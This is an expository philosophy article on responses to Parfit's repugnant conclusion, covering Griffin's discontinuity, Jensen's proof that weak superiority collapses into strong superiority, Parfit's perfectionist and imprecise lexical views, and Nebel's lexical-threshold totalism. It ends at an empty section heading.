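# Lexical, perfectionist and discontinuity responses to the repugnant conclusion

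## The repugnant conclusion and Griffin's claim that enough of one good can outrank any amount of another

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Its best-known puzzle is the repugnant conclusion, the claim that for any number of excellent lives, some number of lives barely worth living would be better. Derek Parfit named it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he compared a population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life to a far larger population whose lives are barely worth living. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, calls the lower lives "mediocre" for short and makes the comparison starker by noting that the larger population could consist of oysters, or of newborn infants, whose short lives contain only mild pleasures.

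Many philosophers reject any theory that implies the repugnant conclusion. Others accept the conclusion, and Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, hold that a theory can be minimally adequate without avoiding it. Some who want to avoid it hold that enough of the best lives, or of the best things in life, outranks any quantity of lesser ones. Philosophers call these views lexical, after the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and only then by the second. Baker, in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, says they are popular because they can avoid the repugnant conclusion and still satisfy the conditions in the field's central impossibility theorems, which prove that no theory can have every feature on some attractive list.

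### How addition leads to the conclusion

The conclusion follows quickly from totalism, the view that one population is better than another if and only if it contains a greater sum of well-being. Suppose a real number represents the value of each life, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad, 100 for an excellent life and 1 for a mediocre one. Ten billion excellent lives add up to a trillion, and a trillion and one mediocre lives add up to slightly more. If a mediocre life is worth only a thousandth, the larger population must exceed a thousand trillion, but a large enough population still has the greater total. This follows from the Archimedean property of the real numbers: for any positive x and y, however small x and however large y, there is a whole number n such that nx exceeds y. Here x is the value of one mediocre life and y is the total value of the excellent ones. Parfit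 compared the larger population to a vast heap of bottles that each hold one drop of milk, which together can hold more milk than any given number of full bottles if there are enough of them.

Many ordinary goods do trade off in this way. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, give the example of a traveller who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen, but who would plausibly choose Copenhagen if that trip were long enough. An ordering of values is Archimedean when enough of any good, however small, outweighs any fixed amount of another.

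The same puzzle arises within a single life, where years are added instead of lives. J. M. E. McTaggart (1927) imagined a life that lasts a million years and is excellent throughout in knowledge, virtue, love, pleasure and intensity of consciousness. He compared it with an "oyster-like" life that has very little consciousness, a very slight excess of pleasure over pain and no capacity for virtue or love. McTaggart thought the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough. He predicted that others would find this conclusion repugnant, and many do.

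Nebel uses the parallel to identify the source of the repugnance, comparing some very long oyster-like lives with a much larger number of very short ones. It is not hard to believe that enough of the short lives would be better, even though a huge number of small things again outweighs a smaller number of large ones. So people seem to recoil from the original comparison because it involves losing the richer goods that excellent lives contain and oyster-like lives lack. Anyone who thinks the repugnance comes only from our poor grasp of very large numbers has to explain why equally large numbers cause no discomfort here.

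### Trumping and discontinuity

James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) drew a distinction central to the later debate. In Griffin's terms, a value A "trumps" a value B if any amount of A, however small, outranks any amount of B, however large. There is "discontinuity" between them if enough of A outranks any amount of B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a related form of discontinuity, in which any amount of A outranks further amounts of B once a person has enough B. Writers on population ethics have mostly adopted the version in which enough of A outranks any amount of B.

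Griffin thought discontinuity more plausible than trumping, and illustrated it with a single life. He suggested that fifty years at a very high level may outrank any number of years with only a small surplus of simple pleasure over pain. The fifty years include satisfying personal relations, some understanding of what makes life worthwhile, appreciation of great beauty and the chance to accomplish something, all of which are out of reach at the lower level. He thought each further year of simple pleasure can add as much value as the one before, rather than less, and the total still never reaches the value of the fifty good years, which he called "the suspension of addition".

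Griffin applies the idea to population ethics in a note to the book, which Jensen (2007) quotes at length in *Superiority in Value and the Repugnant Conclusion*. Griffin wrote that Parfit's reasoning treats well-being as measurable on a "single continuous additive scale", where a low number added to itself enough times must exceed any larger number. This seemed to Griffin untrue of the goods within one life, and he thought it likely that the same would hold across lives. He suggested that a certain number of people at a high level may therefore be better than a very much larger number whose lives are just worth living. The slide towards the larger population could stop where people lose the capacity to appreciate beauty, to love deeply and to accomplish anything beyond staying alive.

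That step from one life to many is substantive. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that a person could consistently hold that trivial pleasures can always make up for finer ones within a life, but deny that lives of trivial pleasure can make up for finer lives in a population. Griffin's fifty-year example therefore gives some support to his claim about populations but doesn't establish it.

The general idea is much older than Griffin. John Stuart Mill held that competent judges would not give up certain pleasures for any quantity of others, and John Henry Newman made a similar claim about sin and pain. W. D. Ross thought that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue.

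### Strong and weak superiority

In *Millian Superiorities* (2005), Arrhenius and Rabinowicz gave exact definitions of Griffin's trumping and discontinuity, and their terms, slightly adjusted, are now standard. Excellent lives are strongly superior to mediocre ones (Griffin's trumping) if a single excellent life is better than any number of mediocre lives. They are weakly superior (Griffin's discontinuity) if some number of excellent lives is better than any number of mediocre lives. Strong superiority implies weak superiority, since that number can be one.

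Weak superiority is enough to defeat the repugnant conclusion. The conclusion is a claim about every number of excellent lives, so it is false if there is even one such number that no number of lives barely worth living can outweigh. It is easy to believe that ten billion flourishing people would be better than any number of people living what Parfit pictures as a life of muzak and potatoes, but much harder to believe that a single flourishing person, alone in the world, would be. Strong superiority also makes this second claim. In support of his view that lexical superiority in its standard form is implausibly extreme, Nebel quotes John Rawls, who gave the basic liberties lexical priority in his theory of justice but still wrote that "in general, a lexical order cannot be strictly correct". Nebel later adds that most defenders of lexical views in population ethics seem to have only weak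 superiority in mind.

Whether they can have it depends on three principles, each of which looks innocent:

- Separability: how two populations compare does not depend on people who exist, equally well off, in both. X is at least as good as Y just in case X together with some further group is at least as good as Y together with that same group.
- Transitivity: whenever X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, X is also at least as good as Z.
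- Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.

Separability is the least familiar of these and has a practical appeal. It explains why someone deciding whether to create people can ignore the welfare of the long dead and of anyone who may live on distant planets.

### Why weak superiority collapses into strong superiority

Jensen (2008), in *Millian Superiorities and the Repugnant Conclusion*, proved that where value is additive, weak superiority implies strong superiority. The proof needs only the three principles above. To use Nebel's figures, suppose that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre lives, but that one excellent life is not. Then there is some number of mediocre lives, say one million, that one excellent life is not better than, so by completeness the million mediocre lives are at least as good as the one excellent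 life. Replacing each of the ten billion excellent lives with a million mediocre ones therefore gives a population that is at least as good, which contradicts the assumption that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre lives.

1. Start with ten billion excellent lives. Remove one and put a million mediocre lives in its place. The other 9,999,999,999 people are the same on both sides of the comparison, so by separability the new population is at least as good as the old one.
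2. Replace another excellent life in the same way. Separability applies again, with a slightly different group of bystanders, and by transitivity the result is at least as good as the population at the start.
3. Continue until no excellent lives are left. Ten billion replacements of a million lives each make 10¹⁰ × 10⁶ = 10¹⁶ mediocre lives, and these are at least as good as the original ten billion excellent ones.

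That contradicts the assumption that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre lives. The same reasoning applies to any number of excellent lives. If q mediocre lives are at least as good as one excellent life, then mq mediocre lives are at least as good as m excellent lives. So if some number of excellent lives is better than any number of mediocre lives, one excellent life must be too.

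The result is especially awkward for Griffin, who wanted mediocre lives to be able to add up to a few excellent lives but never to "enough" of them. Jensen takes the talk of a value that stays constant as it accumulates to assume that value is additive, and additivity requires separability. Griffin's position is impossible on an additive scale, because if mediocre lives cannot add up to ten billion excellent lives, they cannot add up to one.

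Jensen stated separability as a two-way principle, but Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, shows that one direction is enough. Under this weaker condition, replacing a thing with one at least as good, inside any larger whole, gives a whole that is at least as good. The proof uses only replacements of this kind. It doesn't need the converse, that if the replacement gives a whole at least as good, then the new thing is at least as good as the one it replaced. Cato shows that the two conditions differ by describing an ordering that satisfies the weaker one but violates full separability. In this ordering, adding a certain object makes no difference to any whole that contains a particular second object, and everything else is incomparable. So a defender of weak superiority gains nothing by giving up only the converse.

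### Four ways out

Anyone who rejects the repugnant conclusion on Griffin's grounds must accept strong superiority or give up separability, transitivity or completeness.

Strong superiority is a little less extreme than it sounds, because an excellent life need not have infinite value. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note that if it did, it would be hard to see how two excellent lives could be better than one, whereas a lexical ordering can easily rank two above one. But strong superiority has serious problems. If the smallest realisation of a higher good outranks any quantity of lower goods, the higher goods can still add up among themselves. A large enough population of people who barely realise one important value would then be better than any given number of excellent lives, which Jensen also finds "rather repugnant". Jensen also points to the result that a single person who suffers to any finite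 degree would outweigh the good in any number of mediocre lives, so that it would be better if none of them existed. Strong superiority also implies a sharp jump somewhere along any gradual scale from excellent lives to mediocre ones.

If we give up separability, the value of a mediocre life can depend on how many others there are. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz illustrate this with artificial numbers. One object of a lesser kind is worth 2, and each further one adds half as much as the one before, so the total goes 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and never reaches 4. One object of a better kind is worth 3, and the value added by each further one declines at the same rate. One better object is worth less than three lesser ones (3 against 3.5), so the better kind is not strongly superior. But two better objects are worth 4.5, more than any number of lesser ones, so the better kind is weakly superior.

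Jensen proves that any view with weak but not strong superiority must put a ceiling on the total value of mediocre lives if it keeps transitivity and completeness. Additional mediocre lives must then eventually add less value, but he can think of no reason, at least none to do with beneficence, why one of two people at the same level of welfare should count for more than the other. Nebel objects that the value of creating someone would depend on populations nobody in the situation can affect. Griffin himself had ruled out diminishing value as the explanation for why enough of one good can outrank any amount of another. Jensen also considers a reading on which Griffin ranks populations by direct judgement, without summing anything, but finds that the ceiling still follows.

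Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued that "better than" need not be transitive. If they are right, each of the ten billion substitutions can leave things no worse, yet the final population can be worse than the first. They support this claim with long sequences of cases. In one that *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* discusses, every step makes a pain slightly milder and a hundred times longer. Each step seems to make things worse, yet the last outcome, 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain, seems better than the intense pain at the start. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin adds that if transitivity is true, its truth doesn't follow from the meaning of "better than" or the logic of the relation.

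Few participants in this debate have followed them. Nebel treats transitivity as non-negotiable, and Jensen argues that one of Temkin's cases relies on two conflicting notions of aggregation. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues more modestly that there are several ways to settle which option in such a sequence is best overall, whether or not betterness is transitive. This weakens the challenge but does not remove it, because the intuitions about the individual steps still conflict.

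The proof uses completeness only to move from "one excellent life is not better than a million mediocre lives" to "the million are at least as good as the one". Without completeness, the two populations may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. Nebel illustrates this with two Beatles albums, *Revolver* and *Rubber Soul*, neither of which seems better. Adding a great song to *Revolver* would make it better than the original *Revolver*, but it need not make it better than *Rubber Soul*. If the two albums had been equally good, the improved *Revolver* would have to be better than *Rubber Soul*. If one excellent life and a million mediocre lives are likewise incommensurable, the first substitution in the proof fails. Ten billion excellent lives can then be better than any number of mediocre lives, even though one excellent life is not, without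 violating separability or transitivity.

Most earlier views of this kind gave up transitivity or separability. Thornley observes in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* that a theory can keep both if it represents the value of a life by a vector, a list of numbers, instead of a single number. Nebel uses such vectors and also rejects completeness. Parfit first defended the priority of the best things in life without either idea, but in his last work he too came to hold that some populations are only imprecisely comparable.

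## Parfit's perfectionism and his later imprecise lexical view

In 1986, the year Griffin published *Well-Being*, Parfit suggested his own way of giving priority to the best things in life. His essay *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit 2004) describes a vast population, Z, whose members never suffer but have little beyond muzak (piped background music) and potatoes. Parfit wanted to explain why Z would be worse than ten billion excellent lives.

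Parfit begins with a choice between two futures for one person. In the Century of Ecstasy, the person lives for another hundred years, all of extremely high quality. In the Drab Eternity, the person lives for ever on muzak and potatoes. If we simply add up the value in each, the Drab Eternity comes out better, as McTaggart's oyster-like life did. But Parfit thinks the Century of Ecstasy would be better for him, and that no amount of the Drab Eternity's value could be as good. He then asks whether a similar claim holds for whole populations.

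### Losing Mozart

Parfit needs such a claim because he has a strong argument that Z would be better. It starts with a world, A+, that contains two groups with a high quality of life. In a second world, Alpha, both groups are at level 105, and a great many other groups live at level 45 on distant planets. It is hard to deny that Alpha is better than A+, since everyone in A+ would gain and the extra people have lives worth living. If Alpha then changes into Beta, the best-off group loses a little and an equally large worse-off group gains much more, which also looks like an improvement. Enough changes of these two kinds lead to Omega 100, an enormous population whose lives are all barely worth living.

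Parfit sees no hope of resisting the move from A+ to Alpha, so he has to resist some of the redistribution. An elitist could do so by holding that the condition of the best-off people matters most, but Parfit finds that view morally monstrous. He appeals instead to perfectionism, the view that a change is for the worse if the world loses one of the best things in life, even if the people affected receive a great net benefit. These things include the best creative work, aesthetic experience and personal relationships. Suppose that Mozart's music disappears in the move from Alpha to Beta, then Haydn's in the next move, then Venice, then Verona. A perfectionist can reject the move to Beta because the world loses Mozart's music. The best-off people still lose only a little, as the argument requires, because many extra performances of Haydn could nearly make up for losing a few of Mozart.

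Perfectionism and elitism can imply different rankings of the same populations. Parfit imagines a larger population in which people hear good music only a few times in their lives, but the music is better than anything a smaller, better-off population hears. He would no longer think the larger population worse. An elitist would still object, because the best-off people are worse off than they could have been.

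Parfit raises several difficulties for his own perfectionism. He rejects what he calls the Nietzschean view, that preventing great suffering ranks wholly below creating or preserving the best things, but he sets this problem aside because his imagined worlds contain no great suffering. A more damaging problem is that good things lie on a fairly smooth range. Haydn is close to Mozart in quality, other music is close to Haydn, and so on down to muzak, even though Mozart and muzak may seem to belong to different categories. It is hard to believe that the best outranks any amount of what is nearly as good, and most people's preferences about their own futures count against this claim.

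Perfectionism loses its appeal near the bottom of the range. If the best thing left in the world is a bad performance of Ravel's *Bolero*, and the next world has only a worse one, nobody would refuse great benefits to the worst-off people to save the better performance. Parfit concludes that the perfectionist must object at the start, when Mozart's music disappears. But if every later change were an improvement, Omega 100 would be better than Beta, a world that still has Haydn and Venice, and that is hardly less repugnant. So the perfectionist has to reject a series of early changes, with no obvious place to stop. Parfit wrote that this view "seems to me, at times, crazy", but he could not see how else to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

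### Undiminished value without a scale

Thirty years later, Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, defended what he called the Imprecise Lexical View. On this view, every life worth living makes the world better, and the value of adding another does not diminish as their number grows. Yet the existence of enough people with a high quality of life would be better than the existence of any number of people whose lives are worth living but in certain ways much less good. This is a form of weak superiority that puts no ceiling on the value of mediocre lives. Parfit rejects a ceiling because we could not plausibly put one on the badness of lives full of suffering, and he doesn't think we can treat good lives differently.

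Parfit accepts that these claims contradict each other if real numbers represent value, and concludes that such values do not lie on a single scale. Five minutes of ecstasy, he says, could not be precisely 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement. Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists, and Einstein than many bad composers, but Einstein and Bach could not have been precisely equally great. More knowledge would not make these comparisons precise. Parfit uses "imprecisely equally good" to mean incommensurable.

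Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, argues that the conflict returns even without precise numbers. Let A be the excellent population, Z the mediocre one, and Z+ a population like Z but ten times as large. A gamble that will produce either A or Z seems worse than the certainty of Z+ if the chance of A is small enough. Suppose it is worse when that chance is one in a hundred. Then the difference in value between Z and A must be less than a million times the difference between Z and Z+, or the gamble would be better. But if extra lives keep their full value, a population a trillion times larger than Z+ improves on Z by more than a million times as much as Z+ does. That population would therefore be better than A, contradicting the lexical view.

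Parfit could reply that the gamble is never worse than the certainty of Z+, only incommensurable with it. *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, Beard and Kaczmarek's sympathetic reconstruction of his late work, similarly suggests that giving up a small chance of keeping the best things in return for more well-being might be neither better nor worse. But to work against Thomas, this reply has to hold even when the chance of A is one in a trillion trillion, which is hard to accept.

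### The Continuum Argument

Parfit relies more on imprecision in his answer to what he calls the Continuum Argument. The argument's premise is that, for any population with a certain quality of life, some much larger population with a slightly lower quality of life would be better. Applied repeatedly, the premise seems to lead from excellent lives down to mediocre ones, and because "better than" is transitive, the last population would be better than the first. If all such comparisons were precise, anyone who denied the premise would have to say that some slight loss of quality outweighs any gain in numbers, which is hard to believe.

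Parfit holds that the larger population is neither better nor worse than the smaller one, however large it is. He illustrates this kind of comparison with careers. Being a writer might not be better than being a doctor, and being a doctor might not be better than being a slightly less successful writer, yet being the more successful writer would be better than being the less successful one. "Not better than" is therefore not transitive when comparisons are imprecise, although "better than" still is.

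Parfit applies this to a series of imaginary people who stop developing at earlier and earlier ages. Perhaps no number of the best adult lives would be better than every number of the best lives of people who stop developing at twelve. The same could be true of people who stop at twelve compared with people who stop at eleven, and so on down to one. Parfit can accept all this and still hold that enough of the best adult lives would be better than any number of lives with only the pleasures of a baby that never develops.

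Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, argues that Parfit didn't need imprecision to answer the Continuum Argument, because the argument is invalid. Its premise guarantees that for any population there is a better one with a lower quality of life, but not that a sequence of such populations ever reaches mediocre lives. If quality starts at 100 and falls by 10, then by 5, then by 2.5, and so on, it never gets as low as 80. The premise can therefore be true and the repugnant conclusion false, even if every comparison is precise. Broome agrees that a stronger premise, which supplies a finite sequence of steps, yields the conclusion, but he thinks that premise is not really defensible. His objection does not affect Parfit's other arguments, since they do not rely on ever-smaller steps.

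### Raising, adding and redistributing

The Up Down Argument reaches a version of the repugnant conclusion in two steps. Let N be the number of people in the starting population.

- A: N people at level 100.
- Alpha: N people at level 200, and a million times as many at level 1.
- Y: the same number of people as in Alpha, all at level 2.

Alpha seems better than A, because N people in Alpha have a much higher quality of life than anyone in A, and everyone else in Alpha has a life worth living. Y seems better than Alpha, because it has the same number of people, with almost twice as much total well-being (about 2,000,002N compared with 1,000,200N), shared equally. So Y seems better than A.

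Parfit accepts that Alpha is better than A but denies that Y is better than Alpha. When the best lives fall from level 200 to level 2, the world loses all its art and science, its deep loves and friendships, and its morally good people. He thinks this loss makes Y worse than Alpha despite the gains in well-being and equality. This is his 1986 perfectionism applied to a much larger loss than that of Mozart's music. Parfit leaves open whether someone who could choose only between Alpha and Y should choose Y anyway, for the sake of the people who would gain. Either way, he thinks it would be wrong to choose Y over A.

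His last argument avoids the large loss of quality. It again starts with A, where N people are at level 100. In Raised A Plus, N people are at level 101 and a million times as many are at level 95. B has as many people as Raised A Plus, all at level 99. Parfit thinks we could not defensibly deny that Raised A Plus is better than A. B then seems better than Raised A Plus, since for each person who falls two levels, a million people rise four. If so, B is better than A, and similar reasoning leads from level 99 to 98, and so on down to mediocre lives.

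Parfit replies that B and Raised A Plus are incommensurable. B has more well-being and more equality, but the best things in people's lives are slightly worse there. He admits that the claim of incommensurability "would not be in itself plausible", because the best lives fall only from 101 to 99. He defends it with the general rule that an argument fails if denying one of its premises is less implausible than accepting its conclusion. He finds the repugnant conclusion much harder to believe than the incommensurability of these two worlds.

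The rule is reasonable, since it resolves an inconsistency by dropping the claim with the least support. But in 1986, discussing a simpler paradox, Parfit warned against rejecting a belief only because it conflicts with the others, since someone could say that of any belief in the set. To escape the paradox, he wrote, we must find the belief doubtful "without considering the rest of the argument". By his own admission, his claim about B and Raised A Plus does not pass that test. The later rule also compares one denial with the repugnant conclusion, but the argument can restart at every level. Parfit must therefore either repeat his implausible claim at many levels or let a single small step block the whole descent.

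In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius adds a point he credits to the philosopher Jimmy Goodrich. Even if Parfit's claim is less implausible than the repugnant conclusion, another way of avoiding that conclusion may be less implausible still.

### Is there a conflict of values?

Parfit's appeal to conflicting values came partly from Arrhenius. In the lecture on which the 2016 paper is based, Parfit had attributed imprecision to differences in population size. Arrhenius criticised this and urged him to look at conflicts between values. Parfit changed his view just before publication. He needed the change for his last argument, because Raised A Plus and B contain the same number of people.

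Arrhenius doubts that the revised explanation works there either. The best things in life may get slightly worse for N people but better for a million times as many, whose lives rise from 95 to 99. B would then be better in quality too. Parfit could reply that only the very best things in the world count, as when Mozart's music disappears. But then a tiny decline in what a few people enjoy would prevent B from being better, no matter how many others gained. Arrhenius calls this kind of imprecision "greedy" and thinks that B should eventually be better if enough people gain.

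He also imagines that people have the same best things in both worlds and differ only in how much pain they suffer. There would then be no loss of quality to weigh against the gain in equality. The same possibility arises for mediocre lives. Sixty splendid years followed by twenty years of horrible suffering might add up to a life barely worth living. Parfit called a world of such lives Roller-Coaster Z but set it aside. Arrhenius argues that he cannot safely ignore it, because if Roller-Coaster Z can be better than A, then so can an equally large world of muzak and potatoes, provided everyone there is slightly better off than in Roller-Coaster Z.

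Parfit's best reply is probably that great suffering also makes a qualitative difference. Beard and Kaczmarek find hints of this reply in his unpublished draft about ancient Greece. Parfit suggests there that the Greeks ought to have abolished slavery even if this had meant losing most of their great achievements, and that the resulting history might have been neither better nor worse than the actual one. If great suffering can count against an outcome in this way, Roller-Coaster Z need not be better than A. Parfit never worked out this reply in print, and he would still have to explain what happens when suffering increases by small steps.

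### A minute of ecstasy

In *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, Fanciullo describes a version of Short-lived Z in which each person lives for one minute that is exactly like a minute of an excellent life. Since these lives differ from excellent lives only in duration, he sees no source of imprecision, so a large enough number of them would be better than A. Parfit had described a similar world, and thought it significantly less repugnant to prefer it because it would still contain some of the best things in life.

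Fanciullo then adds a hundred drab years to each life and spreads the minute of ecstasy through them. This seems to make each life better, because it adds something good and takes nothing away. Because there is no trade-off between values, Parfit cannot call the two populations incommensurable. So the new population is also better than A, although it is almost identical to the world of muzak and potatoes. Parfit could accept this result, since he said in 1986 that a world which keeps the best things, spread very thinly, is less repugnant than one without them. Fanciullo replies that if one minute in a century makes the conclusion acceptable, the original conclusion can't have been very repugnant.

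A better reply is that a minute is too short for most of the best things in life. Nebel (2015) similarly notes in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* that appreciating Mozart's music in a valuable way may require knowledge and experience that take years to acquire. Fanciullo gives his one-minute people the memories of a full life, but remembering a friendship that never existed is not the same as having a friend. If friendship and achievement need time, Short-lived Z lacks them, and Fanciullo's argument fails at its first step. The argument would still apply to any of the best things that can fit into a minute.

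Nebel also asks whether the best things are good for the people who have them or only make the world better. If they only make the world better, perfectionism can't explain why the Century of Ecstasy would be better for the person who lives it. If they are part of well-being, a world without them may contain less well-being. Parfit would then not need to claim that Y is worse than Alpha despite containing more well-being that is more equally shared.

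## Nebel's totalism with lexical thresholds

Nebel treats the best things in life as part of well-being. This lets a totalist reject the repugnant conclusion and still hold that more well-being is always better, but it requires a different account of what a sum of well-being is.

### Well-being as a pair of numbers

In the usual argument from totalism to the repugnant conclusion, one real number represents the value of each life. Nebel rejects this step. He follows the economist Amartya Sen, who denied that well-being is a "homogeneous magnitude" and treated it as a vector. In the simplest case the vector has two entries, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher called the important and the trivial. The important part might include friendship, knowledge and virtue, and the trivial part mild sensory pleasure, though the theory does not depend on this division.

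Each life then has a pair of values (i, t). A neutral life is (0, 0), a mediocre life has i = 0 and t above 0, and an excellent life has i above 0. We find a population's total by adding the important parts and the trivial parts separately. Two excellent lives at (10, 0) and three mediocre lives at (0, 1) together total (20, 3).

We also need a rule for deciding which of two totals is greater. The standard lexical ordering compares the important parts first and uses the trivial parts only to break ties. So (i₁, t₁) is at least as great as (i₂, t₂) if and only if i₁ > i₂, or i₁ = i₂ and t₁ ≥ t₂. The important parts of any number of mediocre lives add up to 0, so even one excellent life makes a greater total. Suppose also that horrible lives have a negative important part, while lives just short of being worth living have an important part of 0 and a negative trivial part. Then no number of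 lives just short of being worth living is worse than one horrible life.

Some philosophers may doubt that this is still totalism. Nebel replies that vectors can be summed just as single numbers can, and that the central claim of totalism, the more well-being the better, is unchanged.

Kitcher described this strategy without endorsing it. Carlson (2015), in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, used the same structure to answer Arrhenius, who had proved that no theory can satisfy five plausible conditions at once. Arrhenius's proof assumes that a finite number of slight steps connects any two levels of welfare. Carlson doubts this because each extra second of mild pleasure seems to improve a very simple life by the same slight amount, yet no number of extra seconds seems to make it as good as the best life we can imagine. He shows that a totalism of lexically ordered pairs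 satisfies all five conditions. Teruji Thomas independently developed a very similar view.

### Why Nebel rejects the standard ordering

The standard ordering makes excellent lives strongly superior to mediocre ones. It also implies that the smallest important gain improves a person's life no matter how much she loses in trivial goods. Nebel finds this too extreme. He wants weak superiority, but Jensen's proof shows that weak superiority implies strong superiority if separability, transitivity and completeness all hold. Nebel keeps the first two and gives up completeness.

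Even without completeness, Nebel has to accept strong noninferiority, the claim that no number of excellent lives is worse than any number of mediocre ones. Suppose instead that a million mediocre lives would be better than one excellent life. By separability and transitivity, two million would be better than two excellent lives, three million would be better than three, and so on. For any number of excellent lives, some number of mediocre lives would be better, which is the repugnant conclusion. So anyone who accepts separability and transitivity but rejects the repugnant conclusion must hold that even a trillion trillion mediocre lives would not be better than one excellent life.

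Nebel thinks this is much easier to accept than strong superiority because of what it implies about choice. Assume that a choice is wrong if and only if a better outcome was available. Suppose we can either spare a prisoner a few hours of torture or cure the minor headaches of a very large number of people. If the hours of torture were strongly superior in badness, it would be wrong to cure the headaches, however many people had them. If the two outcomes are incommensurable, we may do either. But if we could spare the prisoner a year of torture, Nebel thinks it would be wrong to cure the headaches instead.

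### The two thresholds

To get these results, Nebel introduces a threshold, Δ, above which an important gain outweighs any trivial loss. A single threshold is not enough. Suppose Δ is 100 and an excellent life is worth (10, 0). If important gains below Δ could not outweigh any trivial loss, one excellent life would not be better than one mediocre life at (0, 1). Nebel therefore adds a second threshold, δ, for the trivial part. The two thresholds determine how much trivial loss an important gain below Δ can outweigh.

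On the lexical-threshold view, the total in X is at least as great as the total in Y if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. X is ahead on the important part by more than Δ: i(X) − i(Y) > Δ.
2. X is at least as good on both parts: i(X) ≥ i(Y) and t(X) ≥ t(Y).
3. X is at least as good on the important part and worse on the trivial part, but the important gain is large enough relative to the trivial loss: (i(X) − i(Y)) / (t(Y) − t(X)) > Δ/δ.

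Suppose Δ is 100 and δ is 1,000, so Δ/δ is 0.1. One excellent life is ahead of 99 mediocre lives by 10 on the important part and behind by 99 on the trivial part. Since 10/99 is slightly more than 0.1, the excellent life is better. Against 100 mediocre lives, the ratio is exactly 0.1, so the excellent life is not better. The 100 mediocre lives are not better either, because they are behind on the important part. The two populations are therefore incommensurable. Eleven excellent lives are ahead by 110, which is more than Δ, so they are better than any number of mediocre lives.

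| Excellent lives | Total | Better than | Incommensurable with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | up to 99 mediocre lives | 100 or more |
| 5 | (50, 0) | up to 499 mediocre lives | 500 or more |
| 10 | (100, 0) | up to 999 mediocre lives | 1,000 or more |
| 11 | (110, 0) | any number of mediocre lives | none |

Nebel also describes δ as the greatest trivial amount that an important gain of exactly Δ outweighs. This differs from the third condition in an unimportant way, since it would make ten excellent lives better than exactly 1,000 mediocre ones, whereas the third condition makes them incommensurable.

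The view satisfies separability because it depends only on differences between totals, which are unaffected by people who are equally well off in both populations. It also gives a clear source for incommensurability. In his thesis, Nebel had proposed that two things are incommensurable only if each is better than the other in some way. This holds whenever the view makes two populations incommensurable, since one must be ahead on the important part and the other on the trivial part. Arrhenius doubted that Parfit could point to such a conflict in every case where he needed one.

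Suppose we start with eleven excellent lives and replace them one at a time, each with 100 mediocre lives. Each of the first ten replacements produces a population that is neither better nor worse than the one before it, and the eleventh also makes things no worse. After ten replacements, the population is still incommensurable with the original, since it is behind by exactly 100 on the important part and ahead by 1,000 on the trivial part. But the eleventh leaves 1,100 mediocre lives, which are worse than the original eleven excellent ones. The view is consistent, because "not worse than" need not be transitive when some things are incommensurable. Still, someone who made the replacements one at a time, and compared each population only with the one before, could end up with an outcome she should have avoided.

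### Very small amounts of the important good

The thresholds limit exchanges between important and trivial goods, but not exchanges among important goods. Suppose some lives are worth only (0.001, 0). Then 110,001 of them add up to (110.001, 0), which is more than eleven excellent lives. For any number of excellent lives, enough of these lives would be better. If these lives are hardly better than mediocre ones, this is almost as repugnant as the original conclusion.

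Nebel replies that the important good may not come in such small amounts. What matters most may be whether a life is meaningful or autonomous at all, which is a yes-or-no question even though some lives are more meaningful or autonomous than others. Or a life may need a combination of goods, such as all those in Griffin's fifty-year example, to have any important value. Even a life with a low level of important value would then be quite good, and it may not be repugnant to prefer a great many such lives to a few better ones.

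Carlson makes a similar suggestion. More of the same goods can always slightly improve a life that has only one or two kinds of good, but can never make it very good. To become very good, the life must at some point gain a new kind of good, and he thinks this may always be more than a slight improvement.

The combination answer seems stronger than the yes-or-no answer. If every autonomous life has the same important value, enough barely autonomous people would be better than any given number of highly autonomous people. Whether that is acceptable depends on how good a life must be to count as autonomous. Some theories of well-being can use neither answer. Nebel concedes that a hedonist who thinks no pleasure or pain has lexical priority over others cannot avoid the repugnant conclusion within totalism.

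### Doubts about incommensurability

In a footnote to the published chapter, Nebel says that he has come to seriously doubt whether anything is incommensurable. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue in *The case for comparability* (2022) that completeness holds for every comparative expression, including "better". On their view, if two things can be compared in some quality, then at least one has at least as much of it as the other.

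One of Dorr and colleagues' arguments starts from an ordinary inference. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. The same inference seems just as valid with "beautiful", "interesting" and even invented adjectives. But if the two papers could be incommensurable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. Dorr and colleagues think the best explanation for the inference seeming valid is that it is valid. Lexical-threshold totalists have to reject it because, on their view, the one excellent life in the example is not as good as the 100 mediocre lives, but the 100 mediocre lives are not better.

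Opponents can point to cases like the two Beatles albums, where neither seems better, and slightly improving one does not seem to make it better than the other. Dorr and colleagues find such cases less convincing than the inferences. Risberg and Carlsson reply to another set of Dorr and colleagues' arguments in *In defense of value incomparability* (2024). Those arguments rely on the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good.

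The evidence from ordinary inferences has some force, but people rarely test these inferences on cases as strange as comparing one excellent life with a vast mediocre population. But if completeness holds, lexical-threshold totalism fails. Strong noninferiority then becomes strong superiority, and a totalist who keeps separability and transitivity must accept either strong superiority or the repugnant conclusion.

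### Huemer's problem of risk

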